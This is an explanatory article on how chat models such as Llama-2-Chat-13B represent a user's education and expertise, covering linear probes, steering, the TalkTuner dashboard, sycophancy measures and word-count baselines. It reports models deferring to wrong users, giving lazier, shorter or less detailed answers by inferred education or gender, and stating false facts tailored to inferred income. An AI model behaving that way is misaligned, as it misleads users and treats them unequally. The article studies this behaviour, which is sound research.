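# How chat models represent a user's education and expertise, and whether that changes how readily they defer

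## What does it mean for a chat model to hold an estimate of its user's education?

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. Users' messages contain hints about their age, first language, schooling and job. Some of that information ends up in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the conversation, and researchers who study the internals of these models call it the *user model*. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for four pieces of it, including the user's level of education, in an open model, Llama-2-Chat-13B. The education estimate matters partly because a model that represents its user as highly educated might give more advanced explanations and correct that user less often.

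Suppose two users ask a chat model about metoprolol, a drug that doctors prescribe for angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries). One writes, "I am a cardiologist. People who take metoprolol for angina can stop it overnight without any risk, right?" The other writes, "In chronic stable angina metoprolol needs no taper, since beta-receptor upregulation causes no clinically relevant rebound ischaemia on abrupt withdrawal, right?" Both are wrong in the same way, because stopping the drug suddenly can worsen angina and can trigger a heart attack. The first user writes in everyday English but gives a *stated credential*, an explicit claim about oneself. The second user says nothing about themselves, but few people without medical training would write such a technical message. It shows *implied expertise*, which is knowledge or schooling that is evident from vocabulary, grammar or content.

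A good answer corrects both users. Whether a particular model does so might depend on how it represents each of them, and finding that out requires examining its internal representations.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identification number. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. This vector is initially the same whatever the surrounding text, and the model's layers then revise it based on that text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball"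 came earlier in the text.

Each layer has two parts. An attention block brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a feed-forward block then transforms that vector on its own. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its result, so that, in the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, the vector after a layer is

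x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x)).

This running sum is the *residual stream*. Each token has its own, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel that all the components read from and add to. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, it is a vector of 5,120 numbers. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the last vector in a message is the only one there that can draw on the whole message. That makes it the natural place to look for an estimate of the user.

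### How researchers read activations and change them

None of the 5,120 numbers comes with the label "education". A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that searches for it. Researchers run the model on many conversations for which they know the user's education, save the vector x from one layer each time, and fit a list of weights θ so that

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

comes out near 1 for, say, college-educated users and near 0 for everyone else. The angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the vectors had three numbers instead of 5,120, with x = (2, −1, 0.5) and θ = (0.8, 0.2, −0.4). The products are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.2, the total is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77. The probe puts the chance of a college education at 77%. The chat model itself stays exactly as it was.

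Keller and Eisenmann point out that neuroscientists use essentially the same method to decode brain scans, with much blurrier data. They also describe a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B. They conclude that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has registered what is true. A model that agrees with the metoprolol claim may have done the same.

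A probe shows that information can be extracted from a model, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not imply the model uses it. A probe for education may also have learned only how educated people write. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that a model has a user model, though they don't show that it lacks one.

One can test whether the model uses a piece of information by changing it. *Steering* replaces x with x + N·v while the model writes its answer, where v is a direction in the space of activations and N sets the strength. The probe's own weights are one choice for v. In the toy example, N = 2 turns x into (3.6, −0.6, −0.3) and raises the probe's output from 0.77 to 0.95, while N = −2 lowers it to 0.38. The probe's output changes by arithmetic alone, so the evidence has to come from the model's answer, such as whether it now explains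 metoprolol differently or corrects the user less often. Even a changed answer may not be due to education alone, because a direction for education may overlap with directions for other things, and steering changes all of them at once.

A *contrast vector* is another candidate for v. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ only in one cue and subtract one set of activations from the other. If the message with "I am a cardiologist" gives (2, −1, 0.5) and the same message without that sentence gives (0.5, −1, 0.7), the contrast vector is (1.5, 0, −0.2). The result from a single pair depends heavily on the particular message, so researchers average over many pairs. The method needs no labels for users' education, and it gives separate vectors for the credential and the jargon, so researchers can compare them.

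*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might agree with the metoprolol claim with probability 0.60 when the credential is present and 0.20 when it is absent. If copying the layer 15 vector at the last token from the run with the credential into the run without it raises agreement to 0.50, that vector carries 0.30 of the 0.40 gap, or three quarters of the credential's effect. If agreement stayed at 0.20, the effect would have to travel by some other route. Zhang and colleagues describe a real case from medicine in which Ahsan and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with a male-associated one. The pronouns in the model's text changed from female to male, and its judgement of whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no. The patient was a character in the text, not the person typing,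 so the case shows that the method works for demographic information but is weak evidence about user models.

### What counts as an estimate

A chat model can hold an estimate of its user's education in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, its activations vary with the user's education regularly enough for a probe to detect. The strong sense, which is the one that matters for deference, also requires the model's later computation to use that variation, so that changing it changes the answer.

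Looking only at a model's answers would be more convenient than examining its activations. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) studies models that infer a user's background from how a question is written and tailor the reply to it. For example, a user who asks what "color" a football is probably means the brown American ball, while one who writes "colour" means the black and white one. To test for this, the researchers rewrite a question in the style of another group, keep its meaning fixed, and check whether the distribution of answers shifts. They chose this indirect method because they thought the interpretability research of the time could not locate the inferred background inside a model and change it there.

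A shift in the answers is evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't show that the model formed an estimate of the user. The spelling "colour" might make "black and white" a more likely continuation without the model representing anyone as British. Similarly, cardiology jargon might change a reply without the model estimating the user's expertise. This is why methods that examine the model's internals are useful despite their problems.

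### Education, expertise, authority and language

Such an estimate could refer to any of at least four properties of a user that are easy to mix up.

A user's years of schooling barely show in a conversation. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label the users in their synthetic chats, the model could not determine a user's education unless it was stated in the chat.

Expertise is specific to a topic. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain, more than the vast majority of people, and the skill to apply that knowledge to new questions. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) says an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it well. Neither definition requires a degree, so a parent who left school at sixteen but has since read everything in print on their child's rare heart condition may be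 an expert on that condition.

A person has authority, or status, when other people grant it. Goldman calls someone a reputational expert if people widely believe they are an expert, whether or not the belief is true. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effects. Pauling had the schooling and an enormous reputation, but he lacked the expertise the question required.

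Finally, sophisticated language is a property of the text, and a person can produce it without the training or practical skill that usually goes with it. The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without being able to do their calculations, and then answered technical questions alongside one of them. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that when nine other physicists compared the two sets of answers, seven could not tell who was who and two took the sociologist for the physicist. In a later round with new questions, specialists in the field gave Collins 25 points out of 32 and their own colleagues 27. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department got 19, and a pair of social scientists got 17. These samples are tiny, and Collins both organised the test and took part in it. But *Experiments with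 interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) also found that people fluent in a specialist group's language could not be distinguished from its practitioners by what they said.

Collins argues that fluency of this kind takes real understanding, not just bluffing, and is enough for reasonable technical judgements, though it doesn't give someone the ability to do the work. The later round also had two lay markers, social scientists with no special background, who gave every group between 17 and 20 points because all the answers looked about equally expert to them. It is an open question whether a chat model sorts its users more like the specialists or more like the lay markers.

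| Person and topic | Schooling | Expertise in the topic | Status | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiologist on metoprolol, typing on a phone in a second language | long | high | high | plain |
| Parent on a child's rare heart condition | short | high but narrow | none | technical |
| Linus Pauling on vitamin C | long | low | very high | technical |
| Collins on gravitational waves | long, in sociology | understands, cannot calculate | an outsider's | technical |

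Our two messages give different evidence about these properties. "I am a cardiologist" implies long schooling, expertise in the topic and status, but is no evidence about language. The technical message shows the user's language directly and is only indirect evidence of the rest. Both are weak evidence. On Goldman's account, credentials are evidence of expertise because they reflect other experts' checks on a person's training, and nobody has checked a sentence in a chat window. Goldman also notes that fluency can mislead, since stylistic polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are.

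Confusing education with expertise can mislead experimenters. A probe that sorts users into "some schooling", "high school" and "college and beyond" is trained to detect schooling but may track language instead. If a model should defer to anyone, it should defer to people with expertise in the topic, which no such probe is trained to detect.

### Deference and sycophancy

*Deference* is how far a model moves towards an answer because the user asserts it. Measuring it takes two runs, one with the user's opinion and one without. If a model picks a given wrong answer on 5 of 100 questions when the user offers no opinion, and on 30 when the user endorses that answer, its deference is 25 percentage points. The tests usually have the user assert something wrong, because when the user is right, it is hard to tell whether the model deferred or already knew the answer.

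Goldman has a good example of why some deference is right. A stranger in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, which the hearer understands but has never considered. Whether the hearer should accept it surely depends on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. By the same reasoning, a cardiologist's word on metoprolol ought to count for more than a random user's, by an amount one can calculate.

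In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) apply this idea to language models. They treat deference to users as one case of a broader, mostly useful process in which a model revises its answer based on information in the conversation. They consider an update warranted if the support available at the time justifies it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. They reserve the term "factual sycophancy" for cases where a model moves towards a user's mistaken belief without any support for it.

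Their measurements suggest that pushing deference towards zero might also make a model disregard reliable sources. When a user suggested an answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the prompt attributed the same suggestion to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it in only 27% of cases, and Sonnet 5 in 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct. So part of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy is a general reluctance to adopt suggestions, regardless of their source.

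Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, define sycophancy differently. They call a response sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less grounded in truth and evidence, for instance because the model omits a correction it should have made. A response can meet this definition even if every sentence in it is true. Under both accounts, a model can side with a user without being sycophantic, and *sycophancy* can mean deference or flattery beyond what the evidence warrants. A credential typed by the user is hard to classify under either account, because Li and colleagues list presenting oneself as an expert among the cues that invite agreement, but it is also weak evidence.

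How much a stated credential counts as evidence depends on what the model already knows. Goldman separates a layperson who must choose between rival experts from an expert who judges a colleague from knowledge of the subject. A model that answers the metoprolol question correctly when nobody pushes it is closer to the expert. It has grounds to treat the user's mistake as evidence against their claim to be a cardiologist, since a real cardiologist would be unlikely to make it.

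Two questions about the metoprolol messages remain. The first is whether the sentence "I am a cardiologist" and a line of fluent cardiology change the same representation inside the model or different ones. The second is whether, if researchers change that representation directly, the model defers more or less readily to a user who is wrong. Answering one does not answer the other. Both cues might shift a single education direction that only sets the reading level of the explanation, while deference depends on the words "I am a cardiologist", which attention can retrieve from the text at any point. Or the credential and the jargon might change separate representations, each of which raises deference on its own.

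## How did the TalkTuner dashboard read and change that estimate?

In 2023 Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist and native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a smart work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces the TalkTuner project back to this exchange. Portuguese adjectives show the gender of the person they describe, so Viégas could see ChatGPT's guess about her gender change. In English she would not have seen the guess, even if it had shaped the advice.

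Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg lead the Harvard group behind the 2024 dashboard paper by Chen and colleagues. The paper's system, TalkTuner, is a chat window beside a panel that shows the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can change each estimate. Deference was one reason for building TalkTuner. In their 2024 public lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg pointed to earlier experiments at the AI company Anthropic, in which models gave people answers that suited their biography and gave lazier answers to people who seemed less educated. If a user model underlies this behaviour, it should be possible to find and change it.

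### Role-played users

Training a probe for education takes many conversations with users whose education the researchers know. Real ones are scarce, so Chen and colleagues generated them with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. They had the model role-play a user with a given attribute over several turns of chat. The education dataset had 4,500 conversations in three classes: some schooling, high school, and college and beyond.

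The method takes little work and gives every conversation a label, but the label records only the role the model was told to play. A language model, not people with a high school education, wrote the "high school" chats, so a probe trained on them learns to tell the model's portrayal of a college graduate from its portrayal of someone who left school early. If the role-played school leavers misspell words, the probe will learn to detect misspellings.

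The gender data originally included non-binary users, but according to Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, both the conversations and the resulting probes confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. The group dropped the category. A caricature of people with little schooling might be harder to notice. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on the project worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and proposed using real conversations. Another problem is that the wording alone reveals the labels almost as well as the probes do, as *How High Is 0.6?* found.

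### The reading probe and the control probe

Education has three classes and a linear probe gives a single number between 0 and 1, so Chen and colleagues used "one-versus-rest" probes, each of which separates one class from the other two. For example, the probes might return 0.10 for "some schooling", 0.35 for "high school" and 0.81 for "college and beyond", and the highest number decides the class. The three numbers needn't add up to 1, because each probe has its own weights. Each class therefore has its own direction in activation space rather than a place on a single scale from uneducated to educated, so pushing the model away from "college and beyond" isn't quite the same as pushing it towards "some schooling".

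The group trained two versions of these probes, which use vectors from different tokens. For the *reading probe*, the researchers added "I think the education level of this user is" to the end of the chat and used the vector at the last token. The next word would have to name an education level, so that vector should contain whatever the model can infer about the user's schooling. For the *control probe*, they added nothing and used the vector at the end of the user's last message, just before the model begins its reply.

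On conversations held back from training, the reading probe classified the education level of 96% of users correctly, and the control probe 93%. Random guessing among three equal-sized classes would be right 33% of the time. Results for the other attributes were similar.

The reading probe scores higher, but the control probe's score is more informative about whether a chat model holds an estimate of its user. The sentence added for the reading probe effectively prompts the model for the user's education. Attention can go back over the whole conversation, so a model could work out the answer then even if it had computed nothing about schooling before. The control probe uses no such prompt and still identifies the correct class 93% of the time. The information is therefore present in an ordinary chat, at the point where it could affect the answer, though it may be information only about the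 text.

Viégas and Wattenberg tested that last possibility for wealth. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe for socioeconomic status indicates a wealthy user. The model may have inferred something about the user, or the probe may be responding to a word associated with wealth. To find out which, they compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison with brands from Kia and Hyundai up to Ferrari and Bugatti. A probe that detected only the words would respond to the car's price in both sentences, whereas one that detected the user's wealth would respond mainly when the user owned the car. They took the result as evidence that the probe captures attributes of the user.

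The design is neat because it keeps the telltale word and changes only whom it belongs to. A stated credential would be easy to test the same way, by comparing "I am a cardiologist" with "George told me his friend is a cardiologist". Implied expertise is harder to test because the jargon in a message is normally the writer's own. The closest equivalent might be to have a user paste in a technical message and explain that a friend wrote it.

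### Steering towards more or less education

To change the estimate, Chen and colleagues added the control probes' weights to the residual stream at layers 20 to 29 of the model's 40, with a strength of N = 8. Each of these ten layers has its own probe, and so its own direction. An addition at one layer carries over to the next, so the additions build up if the directions are similar. The chat history stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the altered activations, or from chance if the model samples its words at random.

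For each attribute, the group wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. The model answered each question under contrasting settings, and GPT-4 then judged which answer fitted which user. The steering counted as a success if GPT-4 matched them correctly. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

| Education | Accuracy in reading the class | Success in steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading probe | 0.96 | 0.87 |
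| Control probe | 0.93 | 1.00 |

On 30 questions, success rates of 0.87 and 1.00 are 26 and 30 successes, a difference of four questions. If the two probes were equally good at steering, all four disagreements would favor the same probe about one time in eight, so the education result is weak evidence on its own. But *Demo of our TalkTuner system* reports as a general finding that the probes that read best did not steer best, and adds that Zou and colleagues observed the same in 2023 with a chatbot's representation of its own states.

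### Why the better reader was the worse lever

The two probes differ only in where their training vectors come from, so that probably explains any difference in their effects. At the end of "I think the education level of this user is", the model is about to produce a word like "college", and part of what separates the three classes at that point is probably preparation for that word. Adding the reading probe's weights while the model is writing about something else therefore pushes it partly towards naming an education level, which it has no reason to do there. At the end of the user's message, the differences between the classes are more likely to be the ones that make the answers differ.

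Both probes also have a more general limitation: the weights that best classify users may not be the best vector for steering the model, because they can include corrections for unrelated features. Suppose one number in the activations is higher for college-educated users but also rises when the topic is formal, and a second number rises only with the formality of the topic. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). That works perfectly for reading the user's education. But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises the first number and lowers the second, which moves the model towards both an educated user and an informal topic. The answer might become more advanced and chattier. Adding (1, 0) would avoid this side effect, although those weights would classify users less accurately.

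Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied this gap between detection and control across 50 concepts and four language models. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words associated with that concept. For a small push along some direction, they show that the change in this probability is approximately

capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

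Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output in any direction. Responsiveness depends on P, the total probability the model already gives to the concept's words. It equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%. Alignment is a correlation, ranging from −1 to 1. It is high when the push mainly makes the concept's own words more likely, and negative when the push suppresses the concept it was supposed to promote.

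The model's output was sensitive to very few directions, equivalent to about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Linear probes had more capacity than random directions, but subtracting one group's average activations from the other's gave a direction with 26% more capacity than the probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probe training to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

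Their concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, were not attributes of the user, and an education estimate would presumably affect a whole answer more than any particular set of words. But the dependence on context fits the TalkTuner result well, because the reading probe's direction comes from an unfinished sentence about the user that never occurs while the model is answering a question. So if steering with an education probe fails to change some behaviour, the probe may just be a poor way to steer the model, and the failure is weak evidence that the user's education doesn't affect that behaviour.

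### What changed in the answers

The best-known example concerns socioeconomic status. A user who lived in Boston asked twice, in the same words, for the best way to get to Hawaii on holiday. When the estimate was "middle", the model recommended flying and mentioned "plenty of airlines that offer direct or connecting flights". When it was "low", the model also recommended flying, but wrote that "there are no direct flights from Boston to Hawaii" and suggested changing planes in Los Angeles, San Francisco or Seattle.

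Whether an airline flies direct from Boston to Hawaii doesn't depend on the passenger's income, so at least one of these answers was wrong. The model changed its answer about whether direct flights exist, when it could reasonably have adjusted for income by mentioning that connecting flights are often cheaper.

As the researchers increased N in the upper-class direction, the model recommended steadily more expensive New York apartments and cars. This is better evidence than a single pair of answers, because random sampling alone would be unlikely to produce a steady rise.

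Chen and colleagues found that the model wrote shorter answers when they steered its estimate of the user's education downward. Shorter answers may suit some readers, but they can also leave out important exceptions or warnings, such as those about a heart drug, that people with less schooling need as much as anyone else.

The success measure doesn't distinguish between these cases. GPT-4 had to decide which answer fitted which user, so a false statement about flights counts as a success if it seems to fit a poorer traveller. In education, if the answers for less schooled users were reliably shorter, GPT-4 could have matched all 30 pairs by length. The perfect score shows that steering had a consistent and recognisable effect on the model's answers, but it doesn't establish that the effect was on education in particular. "Some schooling" also describes most children, so steering towards it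 may partly lead the model to treat the user as a child, which would make answers short and simple as well.

The measure doesn't involve deference either. In response to the metoprolol claim, a model steered towards "college and beyond" might give a long, technical answer that either corrects the user or agrees, and GPT-4 would match either answer to the educated user. *Designing a Dashboard* therefore leaves open whether the education estimate affects how easily a model gives way. A later blog post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, tested this on the same model with grade-school maths problems and found a large effect.

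### The dashboard and its 19 users

The dashboard uses both kinds of probe. After each turn, it shows the probes' outputs as confidence scores next to each attribute, and small cues can change these scores. Weaver writes that even "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age estimate, and that mentioning a transistor radio might change it to "older adult". Users who disagree with an estimate, or are curious, can switch on a control for one of the classes and have the model rewrite its last answer. In one demonstration, setting the gender to male produces an answer with more masculine clothes.

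Chen and colleagues tested the dashboard with 19 people. The probes had been trained on invented users, and this was the first test on real users whose attributes the researchers could check. The estimates improved as the conversations went on, and after six turns their accuracy averaged 78% across age, gender and education, well below the 94% to 98% that the reading probes reached on role-played chats. Part of the drop was to be expected, since the role-players were told to show the attribute and real people mostly talk about whatever they came to talk about. Accuracy also differed between men and women, although with so few participants, one person changes the figure for a single attribute by five percentage points.

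The study is a weak test of the education estimate because its participants were students and highly educated overall. If, say, 17 of the 19 had been to college, a display that always showed "college and beyond" would have been right for 89% of them. We can't tell from the 78% average whether the probe would recognise someone who left school at sixteen, where a mistake would matter most.

The study is more informative about how people react to such a display, which was its main subject. In interviews afterwards, eight participants said they were surprised that the user model existed and was so accurate. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use one in future, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Five felt some discomfort. One participant disliked an AI analysing them from behind the screen, while another reasoned that if the user model was always there anyway, "I'd rather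 see it and be able to adjust it". Another worry was that a person with little money might find it unpleasant to have to set their own status to "low".

Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when its estimates of them were accurate. But the controls also let them look for bias, and some found that the model gave women less detailed answers than it gave men. *Demo of our TalkTuner system* notes that discoveries like this often undermined their trust. Viégas and Wattenberg summed up the participants as having become "wiser and more distrustful". The comparisons were informal, since regenerating an answer once gives only one sample of what the model might have written. Two samples can differ in length by chance, so the comparisons are useful as leads for a proper experiment.

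### Extending the claim to more models

All of this work was on one model, Llama-2-Chat-13B. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a workshop paper from the same group, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended it to several open-weight chat models, whose weights anyone can download. They found linear directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in each model's residual stream, and concluded that the user model plays a causal role in all of these models.

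The argument relies on *causal mediation analysis*, a method for testing whether one thing affects another through a third. Here the chain runs from the user's attribute, as shown in the conversation, to the internal representation, and then to the answer. Chen and colleagues measured each link separately. For the first, they used linear probes to see how the representation changes with the attributes in the input, and deleted single words from a user's message to see how much the probe's prediction changed. For the second, they steered the representation and looked at how the answers to 120 user requests changed.

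The researchers then compared steering with giving the model the user's details in the prompt, and report that the two had the same effect on its answers. This is a stronger result than GPT-4's matching of answers to users, because it provides a reference for how the answers should look if steering works as intended. It also makes it less likely that the probe's direction only makes text seem more or less educated. Details given in the prompt are the cue closest to a stated credential, but the comparison did not test implied expertise.

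To address the complaint about invented users, the group also applied probes trained only on the role-played chats to comments that real people had written on Reddit. Without further training, the probes matched the writers' self-reported gender in 89.5% of cases. So for gender at least, what the probes learn from role-play carries over to real people. They may still be picking up on wording, since a word-count classifier trained on the same chats might also do well on Reddit. The result also may not extend to education, where the invented users may resemble real ones less.

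The mediation argument also has a gap. Even if "I am a cardiologist" shifts the education representation, and shifting that representation makes answers more technical, the sentence may not make answers more technical *through* the representation. The model could attend directly to the word "cardiologist", with the representation carrying little of the effect in normal use. Steering would still work, and would even imitate the effect of the sentence. Chen and colleagues are aware that the problem is difficult, since the cues are subtle and other variables vary with them. A direct check would be to leave the sentence in the prompt and steer the representation back to its value without the sentence. If the answer returned to its plainer form, the representation would have been carrying the effect, whereas if it stayed technical, most of the effect would have come by another route.

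## Do the probes read the model's belief or the wording of the chat?

The main evidence that Llama-2-Chat-13B represents its user's education is the accuracy of the probes. But the model computes its activations from the text of the chat. If the text already reveals the user's education level, a probe can reach 96% accuracy even if the activations only encode the wording.

The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares probing a model to training a classifier on a camera's pictures. The classifier can learn to recognise objects, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to.

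### Control tasks and baselines

Part of a probe's accuracy can come from its own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this ability in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to label words by part of speech, using 45 labels. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of those labels at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the probes again. ELMo can't have learned these random labels in advance, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang call this second task a *control task*. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

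A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo because the network learned the random labels almost as well. This result favours linear probes, the kind Chen and colleagues used for TalkTuner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to interpret probe accuracy.

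A selective probe could still be relying on wording, though. Suppose we shuffled the education labels among the TalkTuner chats. A probe trained on the shuffled labels should get about a third of new chats right, which is chance, so the original probe, at 96%, would look very selective. Its accuracy could still come from misspellings, which correlate with the real labels but not with the shuffled ones.

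Checking whether a probe reads only the wording requires comparing it with a classifier that uses the text and no language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats two baselines, one that always guesses the most common class and one trained on the words of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about a text's authorship, uses four text baselines, including one limited to 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation.

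### Word counts on the TalkTuner chats

In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), independent researcher Pranjal Garg computed a wording-only baseline for the TalkTuner data, the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. Garg counted the single words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters in each conversation, giving less weight to items that occur in many conversations. Garg then trained a linear classifier on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the other 20%.

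This classifier starts with no information about English, so it can associate "university" with college graduates only if the word appeared more often in chats with that label. It still put 97% of users in the right education class (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%).

| Attribute | Word and letter counts | Reading probe | Control probe | Counts trained on GPT-3.5's chats, tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
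| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

All four reading probes score within the confidence interval of the word counts, and all four control probes score below the word counts. When Garg used only the user's side of each conversation, accuracy for education was 98%, so the classifier doesn't need the chatbot's replies.

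By the rule above, the education probes are not evidence of anything beyond the text. The probe had access to the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model but did no better than a tally of letters, since the gap between 0.97 and 0.96 is well within the uncertainty.

### The normalised score

Garg also proposes a common scale for such comparisons. The *floor* is the score that the simple classifier reaches, and the *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could reach from the full text. The normalised score is

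U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

It is 0 when the probe does no better than the word counts and 1 when it recovers everything they miss. The true ceiling for education is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. With the rounded figures, the reading probe gets

U = (0.96 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) = −0.01 / 0.03 ≈ −0.33,

and the control probe gets −0.04 / 0.03 ≈ −1.33. Garg reports −0.24 and −1.17. Rounding of the floor can explain the difference. A fifth of 4,500 conversations is 900, and if the classifier got 871 of them right, the floor is 0.9678. That rounds to 0.97 and reproduces both of the reported scores. With one more correct answer the reading probe's score would be −0.29, and with one fewer it would be −0.20.

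A score that moves this much because of one chat in 900 isn't very useful. U is this sensitive because its denominator is only about 0.03, which turns a small error in the floor into a large error in U. The floor's confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 0.98, and over that range the reading probe's U falls from 0 to −1. If the floor had been 0.50, an error of 0.01 either way would have left U at 0.92. Garg therefore relies on the plain accuracies for the user attributes and treats U as mostly a sign of how little room there was above the floor.

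That lack of room also makes the probes hard to defend. Classifying by word counts gets only about 29 of the 900 test chats wrong, so even a perfect estimate of the user's education could do only about three percentage points better. These chats are therefore a poor test of whether the chat model has a user model.

### Why could GPT-4 not do what letter counts could?

GPT-4 could not tell the education of these role-played users unless the chat stated it, even though it understands text much better than a word-count classifier does. However, the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same source, so it could have learned patterns specific to that source that have little to do with education.

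The probe may have learned patterns in how GPT-3.5 played the users. If GPT-3.5 plays a user with a high school education hundreds of times, it will probably repeat the same topics, greetings and phrases. Suppose its high school users often ask about car repairs and its graduates often ask about research methods. Counting the word "car" would then predict education very well on these chats, even though a sensible reader wouldn't guess someone's education from a question about car repairs. A probe trained on the same chats can learn the same patterns from the activations.

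The results may have less interesting explanations. Many of the chats may state the user's education outright, and the counts could be picking up those statements. GPT-4 may also have avoided guessing, and might have done well if it had been made to choose one of the three classes. Because the conversations are public, one could easily check both explanations by removing every chat that mentions the user's schooling, retraining the classifier on the rest and making GPT-4 guess.

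For the other three attributes, Garg tested the idea about habits by training the classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and testing it on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, and Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style. Style probably doesn't explain the fall for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 0.77. The users in those conversations seem to show their gender less clearly. For age and socioeconomic status, the classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. These scores are five and seven points higher than those of the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, a difference that the change of generator could account for.

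The released education data come only from GPT-3.5, so repeating this test for education would require generating new chats. Education is the attribute for which we know least about how much the cues depend on one model's portrayal of a school leaver.

### A score below the floor does not rule out a user model

Garg doesn't conclude that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model, and another case in the same paper shows why that conclusion would be a mistake. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg trained linear probes to read each square as black, white or empty, and they were right 74% of the time. A baseline that used who had placed each disc but ignored flips was right 80% of the time. This suggests the probes had found nothing beyond what the move list already showed.

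But linear probes reached 99% accuracy, against a baseline of 81%, when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The model did represent the board, and the first set of labels poorly matched its representation.

The education labels could also be a poor match for what the model represents. A chat model has no obvious use for three bands of schooling. It might instead represent how much the user knows about the topic, or how technical the answer should be, and a probe for schooling would pick up only the part that overlaps with schooling.

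The choice between belief and wording is also slightly misleading, because a chat model with no other information about its user has to base any estimate on the wording. The activations would reflect an estimate of the user, and not just the words, if very different messages from similar people produced similar activations and the same word had a different effect when it wasn't about the user.

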